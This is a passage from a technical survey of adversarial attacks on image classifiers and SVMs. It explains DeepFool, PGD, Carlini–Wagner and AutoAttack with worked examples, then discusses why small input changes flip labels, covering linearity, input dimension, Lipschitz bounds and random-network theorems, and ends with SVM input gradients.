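For a nonlinear classifier, DeepFool uses the gradient in place of w and moves the input to where the linear approximation reaches zero. It then computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. With one feature, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. Suppose the score is x² − 0.25, so the boundary is at 0.5, and the attack starts at x = 1. The first step goes to 0.625, the second to 0.5125 and the third to 0.5002. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2%, which takes the input to 0.49.

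With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance from the input to the boundary between its predicted class and each of the others. For each pair, it divides the gap between the two class scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. For an ℓ∞ attack, it divides by the dual norm, ℓ1, instead and moves every feature by the same amount.

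Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, a large image network, its average change was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Some of that gap comes from the choice of norm, since FGSM doesn't minimise the ℓ2 length of the change. In the ℓ∞ norm, on an MNIST network, the figures were closer, at 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM. This comparison is still biased towards DeepFool, because its figure averages a separate distance for each image, while the FGSM figure is a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

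DeepFool can still miss the shortest change, because it stops as soon as the label flips. In the two-feature network, the input (0.8, 0.1) has a score of 4.4 and the second hidden unit is off, so the gradient is (6, −4). One step takes the input to (0.29, 0.44), where the second unit is on and the score is −1.46. The label has changed, so the search ends with a perturbation of length 0.61. The nearest point on the boundary is only 0.45 from the original input, but the gradient there did not include the second unit's effect.

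### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps FGSM's fixed budget but takes many small steps instead of one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early version by Kurakin and colleagues, the basic iterative method, which repeats a small FGSM step and clips the image after each one. The same researchers photographed their adversarial images and found that the one-step examples survived the camera better than the iterative ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterative attack the basis of a general approach to robustness. They defined the attacker's problem as finding

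the maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the ℓ∞ version, PGD works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, by clipping each feature to within ε of its original value and to the legal range.
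5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then perhaps start again from another random point.

A one-feature example shows why small steps help. Let the score be |x − 0.42| − 0.05, which is negative only between 0.37 and 0.47. The attack starts at 0.6 with a budget of 0.3. FGSM moves the input to 0.3 in one step, past the negative interval, and fails. Two steps of 0.1 take the input to 0.4, where the score is −0.03.

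The loss of a network can have many peaks within the budget, and a gradient attack might stop at a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

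They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels out of 255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. The gap between the attacks was smaller on MNIST, where a similarly trained network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

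### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had shown how much an attack depends on the function it optimises. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the shortest change that produces a chosen label t. They minimised

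‖δ‖₂² + c·max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ),

where the Z values are the logits, the class scores before the softmax. The inner difference compares the highest rival logit with the logit of the target. It is positive while the classifier prefers some other label and becomes negative once t wins. With κ = 0, the second term is then zero and the search can concentrate on shortening δ. A larger κ makes it continue until t wins by a clear margin.

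Carlini and Wagner chose this function after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. With randomly chosen target labels, it always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its average change was 4.35. A function that used the target's probability directly succeeded only 55% of the time. That probability is almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary, so the search needed a c of about a million to start moving. With a c that large, the length of the change then had almost no effect on the search.

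The attack keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w without limits. This avoids clipping, which can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The attack finds c by binary search, as L-BFGS attacks do. An unrounded change can be so small that rounding undoes it, so the attack finishes by rounding every pixel to one of the 256 grey levels and, if necessary, adjusting single pixels to repair the result.

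The ℓ∞ version needs another adjustment because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Its gradient doesn't reduce the second largest, so the search can alternate between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes were below it.

The new attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 to reach the easiest wrong label for each image. DeepFool needed 2.11 and 0.85 on the same networks. The new attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ℓ2 attacks, though never more than a few minutes. It also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped the earlier attacks by making gradients vanish.

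### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD still needs a person to choose the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. In the one-feature example, a fixed step of 0.3 moves the input back and forth between 0.6 and 0.3 forever. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a step of 2ε and adds some momentum from the previous move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far. Halving would solve the one-feature example, since a step of 0.15 from 0.3 lands at 0.45, inside the negative interval.

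Croce and Hein secondly changed the loss, because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. The Carlini–Wagner difference avoids this, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. They divided that difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and called the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, but in 32-bit arithmetic the cross-entropy gradient would become zero. The formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to a two-class SVM.

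Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the loss mattered more than the step size. The strongest version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. APGD lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong labels in turn
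- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the shortest change
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks helps because each one can fail badly on some model. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and for that one it was within 0.03 percentage points of the result from an attack that needed far more computation. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that their evaluation with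 PGD had been nearly right. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since a stronger attack may always exist.

### Standard attacks in 2025 and 2026

PGD and AutoAttack are the standard attacks in recent evaluations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which assesses models that combine images and text, calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. In a typical set-up, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD on small networks for 20 steps of size ε/4 with three random restarts, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step. AutoAttack is the stricter test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, uses it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its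 fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

None of these algorithms requires a neural network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used the adaptive-step attack on both kernel SVMs and neural networks. To check that misleading gradients had not distorted the results, they also ran an attack that uses only the models' outputs.

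Models are usually tested at one budget, ε, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that one model can be more robust than another at a small ε and less robust at a large one. On CIFAR-10, changing ε from the RobustBench value moved 17 defences at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Scionis and colleagues recommend attacks that search for the smallest change causing an error, as L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack do, because the size of that change for each input is enough to calculate robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes for four inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.08, robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0.02 and 25% at ε = 0.05.

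Scionis and colleagues chose combinations of such attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defended models, counting each forward or backward pass as a query. In the ℓ2 norm, a combination using 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the models, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In the ℓ∞ norm, no combination matched or beat AutoAttack on more than 10 models. They judged each method against the smallest adversarial changes any attack in their collection found, but smaller ones may exist.

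## Why small changes to the input add up to large changes in the output

A perturbation too faint to notice can change a classifier's answer because it alters every feature. Each alteration shifts the score slightly, and the attacker picks its sign so that all the shifts go the same way. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the total shift can be large. This happens even when the score is linear, so it doesn't require a deep network.

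### Aligned changes and random noise

If every weight in a linear score f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ with d features is either 1/√d or −1/√d, the weight vector has a Euclidean length of 1 for any d. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move adds ε/√d to the score, so all d moves together add ε√d.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each feature rises or falls by ε, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its standard deviation is only ε, because the variances add up to d·(ε²/d) = ε². The aligned change is therefore √d times as strong as typical noise. For ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, the shifts are:

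| Input | Features (d) | Shift from an aligned change | Typical shift from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Whether a shift of 12.2 flips the label depends on how far the score is from zero. If pixels between 0 and 1 varied independently, the standard deviation of this score would be at most 0.5, so a shift of 12.2 would be at least 24 standard deviations. But real pixels vary together, and training produces weights that match the differences between classes, so real scores can be much larger.

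In the ℓ2 norm, √d is also roughly the ratio between the effect of an attack and the effect of noise on a linear score. On MNIST, a change that points along the weights moves the score 28 times as far as typical Gaussian noise with the same average size per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a two-layer network's accuracy to zero with changes averaging 0.063 per pixel. If the network behaved like a linear score, noise would need a size of about 1.8 to have a comparable effect. With noise of 1.0, which leaves the digits hardly readable to a person, about half of the images still got the right label.

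With a linear score, adversarial examples need not be rare, because every point in the vast region on the far side of the boundary gets the other label. Random steps miss that region because they barely move the input toward the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare yet close to almost every input.

### The linear explanation

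*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that adversarial examples arise mainly because deep networks are too linear, whereas early explanations pointed to overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. A digital image usually stores each colour value in 8 bits and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that. A linear score does respond, because the small changes add up. If there are d features and their weights have an average magnitude of m, changing each feature by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the score by εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of features. The paper compares this to "accidental steganography", since the score depends only on the signal that matches the weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

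Designers also make networks fairly linear on purpose, because that makes them easier to train. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, and people who train sigmoid networks try to keep the units in the middle of their range, where the curve is almost straight. The paper predicted that the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear model, would therefore work on networks too.

With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the single-step method gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, an error rate of 89.4%. The linear model failed more often, but the network's wrong answers had higher average confidence (97.6%, against 79.3%). These results show that the loss usually keeps rising along the gradient for some distance, but not that networks are linear throughout, and PGD usually does better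 than a single step.

The paper also tested whether training on random noise of the same size could teach a network to resist attacks, but it hardly helped. Two versions of noise training left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on adversarial examples, while training on adversarial examples lowered the rate to 17.9%. Random noise rarely changes the score much, so it seldom gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

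### Weights shrink as the number of inputs grows

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the predicted growth of the shift from d to √d. Growth in proportion to d assumes that the average weight stays the same size as features are added. In practice, training starts from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, which keeps a unit's output at about the same scale however many inputs it has. The shift is then proportional to d/√d = √d.

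The table shows how much the size of the weights matters. All three rows start from the same classifier at d = 784, with ε = 8/255.

| How the average weight changes with d | Shift at d = 784 | Shift at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.88 | 169 |
| Shrinks as 1/√d | 0.88 | 12.2 |
| Shrinks as 1/d | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Adding features doesn't always make a classifier more sensitive, as the last row shows. A classifier that averages neighbouring pixels has weights that shrink as 1/d, so its sensitivity to an ℓ∞ change doesn't grow with d.

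Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d result also holds for untrained deep ReLU networks. The derivative of the score with respect to one pixel is a sum over paths. Each path runs from the pixel through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. It contributes the product of its weights if all the ReLUs along it are on, and nothing otherwise. The proof finds the average square of this sum:

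1. The weights are independent and average zero. When the sum is squared, the products of two different paths average out to zero, which leaves only the square of each path's contribution.
2. A weight into a unit with n inputs has a variance of 2/n, and each ReLU is on about half the time. Each step of a path therefore multiplies the average square by (2/n) × ½ = 1/n. The output has no ReLU, which adds only a constant factor.
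3. If the hidden layers have 100 and 50 units, a single path contributes (1/d) × (1/100) × (1/50). There are 100 × 50 paths from each pixel, so the total is 1/d.

The typical derivative for each pixel is therefore 1/√d. Adding up d of these gives an ℓ1 norm of about √d, which determines the effect of an ℓ∞ attack. The sizes of the hidden layers cancel out of the calculation. Adding a layer creates more paths but weakens each one proportionally, so a deep network starts out no more sensitive than a shallow one. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Starting with smaller weights would reduce the gradient, but the signal in a deep network would then shrink toward zero and prevent training.

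The gradient's ℓ2 norm does not grow with d, so neither does the effect of a fixed ℓ2 budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues get √d growth in every norm because they scale the budget to keep the average change per pixel the same as d grows. In the ℓ2 norm, the budget therefore grows as √d.

Average pooling should make a network more robust. An average-pooling layer replaces a block of n neighbouring values with their mean, so its weights are 1/n, smaller than the usual 1/√n. On CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the image. All had similar accuracy, and the ones with average pooling were the most robust, though less so than the theory predicted. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training.

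### What happens after training

Training changes the weights, so the theorem no longer applies. To test whether the √d growth continues after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each combination of image size and strength of PGD adversarial training. At every size, the networks had the same number of weights and their filters covered the same share of the image. In the tests, PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, a fifth of one grey level.

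The largest images have 64 times as many features as the smallest but no extra information. Accuracy on unmodified images was the same at every size. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew linearly with √d, and the networks became easier to fool. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall.

The experiment is good evidence that the classifier, not the data, caused the growth. A network could average each block of copied pixels and then classify the original small image. No ℓ∞ attack could then do more damage on the large image than on the small one, but standard training didn't produce such a network.

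Longer training made the networks more accurate but also more vulnerable. For networks trained on the largest images with little or no adversarial training, the test error rate fell throughout training. But the cross-entropy loss on the test set began to rise after about 40 passes through the training data, and the gradients and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave a network that was less accurate but much harder to fool.

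On the training images, the gradients fell steadily after about 50 passes and stopped depending on image size, while on test images they rose and grew with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network tends to return to the large gradients it started with. Part of the gap may reflect the network's greater confidence on the training images, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient without necessarily moving the decision boundary further from those images.

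In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real detail instead of copied pixels. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, a 39-fold range in d. The three tasks were recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food and identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. They trained 192 networks with four architectures, giving each network either no defence or one of three. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

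Higher resolution made attacks easier on all three tasks. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed to fool it fell about 6-fold on food and more than 20-fold on image generators. For an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, the fall varied more, from about 2.5-fold on seeds to 130-fold on generators. If the score and the ℓ2 norm of its gradient both stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold, the same factor by which d rises. The actual fall was smaller for some networks and larger for others.

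In the same results, however, the total ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool the most robust networks rose between the smallest and largest images, by a factor of about 2.7 on food and 1.3 on generators. High-resolution images were easier to attack because the change was spread over more pixels, so each pixel had to change less.

### How layers multiply a change

Depth is another reason to expect deep networks to be sensitive, because each layer can enlarge the change it receives from the layer below. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function can enlarge any change. A score f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for every pair of inputs, so no change to x shorter than |f(x)|/L can bring the score to zero. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives two rules for these constants. For a differentiable score, the smallest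 valid L in the ℓ2 norm is the largest length that the gradient has anywhere. When one function feeds into another, the product of their constants is a valid constant for the combination.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. The constant of a whole ReLU network is therefore at most

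‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

A sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of ¼. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used 1, which makes the bound too large by a factor of four for each sigmoid layer.

In the two-feature network from the earlier sections, the spectral norms are 5.12 and 2.24, so the bound is 11.4. The steepest gradient in the network is (7, −8), with a length of 10.6, so the bound is nearly exact. But an attacker can't determine the distance from a particular input to the boundary from either number. At (0.2, 0.4), the score is −1.4 and the gradient is (1, −4), with a length of 4.12. The local gradient gives an estimated distance of 0.34, while the bound implies only that the distance is at least 0.12. The true distance is 0.17, shorter than the estimate because the first hidden unit switches on along the way and makes the score steeper.

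Szegedy and colleagues calculated the bound for AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The five convolutional layers had values of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers had values of 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000, so the bound, taken literally, would allow an input change of length 0.001 to change the outputs by as much as 790.

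But the product is only an upper limit. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large value does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one can rule them out. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) to show how the bound can be too high. The function's slope is never steeper than 1, but multiplying the layers' constants gives 2, because the product counts both ReLUs as if they could be on at once. They prove that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a layer-by-layer ℓ∞ bound below 2. The gap between the bound and the true steepest slope is larger for functions that go up and down many times.

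Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the gap on the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. For each of 500 photographs, they removed the parts of the layers' matrices that belonged to inactive units and multiplied the rest together. The largest factor by which this combined matrix can stretch a vector is the local Lipschitz constant, which describes the effect of very small changes to that photograph. They also compared the distance between outputs with the distance between inputs for a million pairs of photographs.

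| Measure, for AlexNet's convolutional layers | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' constants | 2,510 |
| Largest local constant around 500 photographs | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio among a million pairs of photographs | 0.0073 |

The product is about 1,700 times as large as the largest local constant. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the layer below may be unable to produce the change that a layer stretches most, and because ReLUs and pooling tend to bring signals closer together. For GoogLeNet, a much deeper network, the product was about 10¹³, but the largest ratio among pairs of photographs was 0.05. Much of the apparent effect of depth therefore comes from how the bound is calculated.

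The other gap in the table, between 1.44 and 0.0073, is again between worst-case and ordinary changes. The difference between two photographs almost never points in the direction that the network stretches most. Zou and colleagues used that direction to attack 50 images. A change of about 1% of the image's length was enough to alter the label, and in one case AlexNet mistook a king snake for a loggerhead turtle. Most of 1,000 random changes of the same length were less effective. The stretching was strongest for tiny changes and much weaker by the time the label changed, so even the local constant doesn't give the distance to the boundary.

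### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can calculate the effect of depth much more precisely when the weights are random. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, found upper and lower limits on the true Lipschitz constant that differ only by a fixed factor. Their main result covers networks without offsets whose layers are very wide. With L hidden layers, the constant is about √(d·ln(eL)) in the ℓ2 norm and d·√ln(eL) in the ℓ∞ norm, where e ≈ 2.718. They didn't use the usual scaling for the weights, and scaling them as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do divides both results by about √d, giving √ln(eL) and √d·√ln(eL).

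The ℓ∞ result has the same √d growth as before, and depth adds very little. Going from 1 hidden layer to 11 raises the depth factor, √ln(eL), only from 1 to 1.8. In the same network, each extra layer multiplies the product of the spectral norms by about 2.8, so ten extra layers multiply it by about 33,000. For networks with offsets, Dirksen and colleagues give a weaker upper limit that grows roughly as the square root of depth, still far slower than the product.

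They also found that the gradient at any one fixed input is nearly as large as the largest gradient anywhere, apart from the factor √ln(eL). An attacker therefore doesn't need to find an unusually steep place. Steepness alone doesn't show that the label will flip, but a series of papers proved that it does:

- *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost all choices of random weights, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the score.
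- *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough in networks with two layers.
- *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends this to any fixed number of layers, as long as their widths are not too different. The proof shows that such networks are very close to linear around the input, which supports the linear explanation.
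- *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the results to activation functions other than the ReLU.

If a linear classifier's weight vector has length 1 and a random direction, the score equals the distance to the boundary and is typically about ‖x‖/√d. Deep networks with random weights have the same typical distance, up to logarithmic factors, so before training they are about as easy to fool as a linear classifier. This distance is about 3.6% of the image's length for 784 features and 0.26% for 150,528. DeepFool fooled the trained GoogLeNet with a change of 0.19%, which is surprisingly close to 0.26%.

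An untrained network labels images arbitrarily, so flipping its label is not really an error. Training could move the boundary away from the data, which these theorems don't cover. But they show that small adversarial changes exist before any training, so overfitting can't be the only cause.

### Whether the data are to blame

A rival explanation is that high-dimensional data make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier, including an SVM. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, if a region contains at least half of the volume, almost every point is close to it. Suppose a classifier labels less than half of all possible images "cat". The other labels then cover more than half, so almost every possible image is close to one not labeled "cat".

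Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace this idea to Gilmer and colleagues, who proved that adversarial examples exist for data on concentric spheres. Later researchers proved similar results for other kinds of data. The best-known theorem, which Shafahi, Huang and others published in 2019, is about inputs whose features lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the probability density of a class is never higher than U, and the classifier gives that class's label to less than half of the space. Then the probability that an input from the class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

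1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 2 and ε = 1, this is 98.6%. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how visible the change is. A change of length 1 averages 0.036 per feature for 784 features and 0.0026 for 150,528.

The theorem assumes that U is small, which means that the images of a class must be spread over much of the space. Natural images occupy only a small part of it, since almost all possible grids of pixels look like static, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that this similarity increases with resolution, so higher-resolution images should be easier to classify.

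Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by estimating how much space each class takes up. They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λd). For the seed images, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes filled a rapidly shrinking fraction of the space as resolution increased. The density must then be at least e^(λd). Even at λ = 0.80, the theorem gives no guarantee unless the average change is about half of the full pixel range, far larger than the changes that fooled their networks, which were typically between 0.1% and 1% of that range.

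These estimates are rough. The method needs more images than features, so the researchers had to create at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. A small volume also doesn't make a robust classifier possible unless the classes are far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say is generally too hard to measure for real images.

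Huster and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to the nearest image of a different class. For 95% of images, this distance was at least 0.98 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They proved that a classifier can therefore label those images correctly under any change smaller than half that distance, which is 0.49 on MNIST and 0.196 on CIFAR-10. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to changes of 8/255, or about 0.03. But the classifier in their proof only compares an input with stored examples and would probably do badly on new images. Their result shows that a classifier can be robust on the known images, but it doesn't show that a training method can find a robust classifier that also works on new ones.

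The concentration theorems don't explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find either. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out that such arguments show only that a nearby adversarial example exists, while in practice one gradient step often reaches one. The random-network theorems explain both why adversarial examples exist and why they are easy to find. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from the shape of the data or from the networks. They didn't test SVMs or other kernel machines. Doing so would help to separate the two explanations, because a limit set by the data would also apply to those models.

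## The input gradient of a support vector machine

An attacker can compute the input gradient of an SVM without backpropagation, because the score is a sum of simple terms and its derivative is a short formula. Biggio and colleagues gave the formulas for linear, polynomial and Gaussian SVMs in 2013.

A linear SVM has the score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b. The derivative for each feature is that feature's weight, so the gradient is w at every input. A kernel SVM has the score Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b. After training, the weights αᵢ, the labels yᵢ and the support vectors xᵢ are constants, so only the kernel changes with x:

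∇f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ).

### Polynomial kernels

The polynomial kernel is (⟨x, z⟩ + c)ᵖ, where c and p are constants. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to x is

∇k(x, z) = p(⟨x, z⟩ + c)ᵖ⁻¹z.

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, describe a small SVM with two features, four support vectors and the kernel ⟨x, z⟩². The table shows the calculation of its score and gradient at x = (5, 1). Each support vector xᵢ contributes 2αᵢyᵢ⟨x, xᵢ⟩xᵢ to the gradient.

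| Support vector | Coefficient αᵢyᵢ | ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ | Contribution to the score | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.000536 | 47 | 1.184 | (0.403, 0.353) |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 46 | −7.998 | (−3.478, 1.391) |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 41 | −1.552 | (−0.605, −0.076) |
| (9, −5) | 0.00417 | 40 | 6.672 | (3.002, −1.668) |
| Total | | | −1.694 | (−0.678, 0.000) |

Adding b = 3.33 gives a score of 1.64, so the label is +1. The gradient shows that an attacker should raise the first feature and leave the second unchanged. The linear approximation predicts that a change of 2.41 will flip the label, but 2.02 is enough because the score falls more steeply as the first feature increases.

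This SVM is also a neural network with one hidden layer. Each support vector is a hidden unit whose incoming weights are the features of xᵢ, whose activation function is t², and whose output weight is αᵢyᵢ. Backpropagation through that network would give the same gradient.

### Gaussian kernels

The Gaussian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²). The gradient of ‖x − z‖² is 2(x − z), so the chain rule gives ∇k(x, z) = −2γk(x, z)(x − z), and the gradient of the score is

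∇f(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x).

Each support vector of class +1 contributes an arrow pointing from x towards it, and each one of class −1 contributes an arrow pointing away from it. To lower the score, an attacker moves x in the direction opposite to the sum of these arrows, which is roughly away from the nearby examples of class +1 and towards those of class −1.

For a given weight, an arrow's length is proportional to r·exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to the support vector. The length is zero at r = 0, peaks at r = 1/√(2γ), and shrinks quickly beyond that. With γ = 1, the peak is at about 0.71, and a support vector 3 units away contributes less than a thousandth as much as an equally weighted one at that distance.

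### What the gradient costs

Computing the score of an SVM with n support vectors and d features takes about n × d multiplications. The gradient reuses the kernel values and needs about n × d more multiplications to add up the support vectors. Computing both therefore takes about twice as many multiplications as computing the score alone, and the ratio is roughly the same for a neural network. For an SVM with 10,000 support vectors on MNIST, the score and the gradient each take about 7.8 million multiplications.

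The sum includes only the support vectors, but their number depends on the size of the training set, which Ranzato and Zanella say can easily reach tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A linear SVM doesn't need to store them. Its weight vector w is the sum Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. The owner can compute this sum once and discard the support vectors, and an attacker who has w already has the gradient.

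### Exact distances for a linear SVM

For most models, dividing the score by the dual norm of the gradient gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary. For a linear SVM it is exact, because a change δ moves the score by exactly ⟨w, δ⟩. The shortest change that reaches the boundary has a size of

- |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm, and
- |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm.

For w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, these distances are 4 and 20/7 ≈ 2.86. With more than two classes, the same formulas apply to the difference between the predicted class's score and each other class's score, as in DeepFool.

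These formulas ignore the limits on pixel values, so the true distance for an image can be longer. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives fast algorithms for finding the shortest change that stays within these limits and changes a linear classifier's decision. In the ℓ2 version, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches 0 or 1, and the remaining pixels must then move further.

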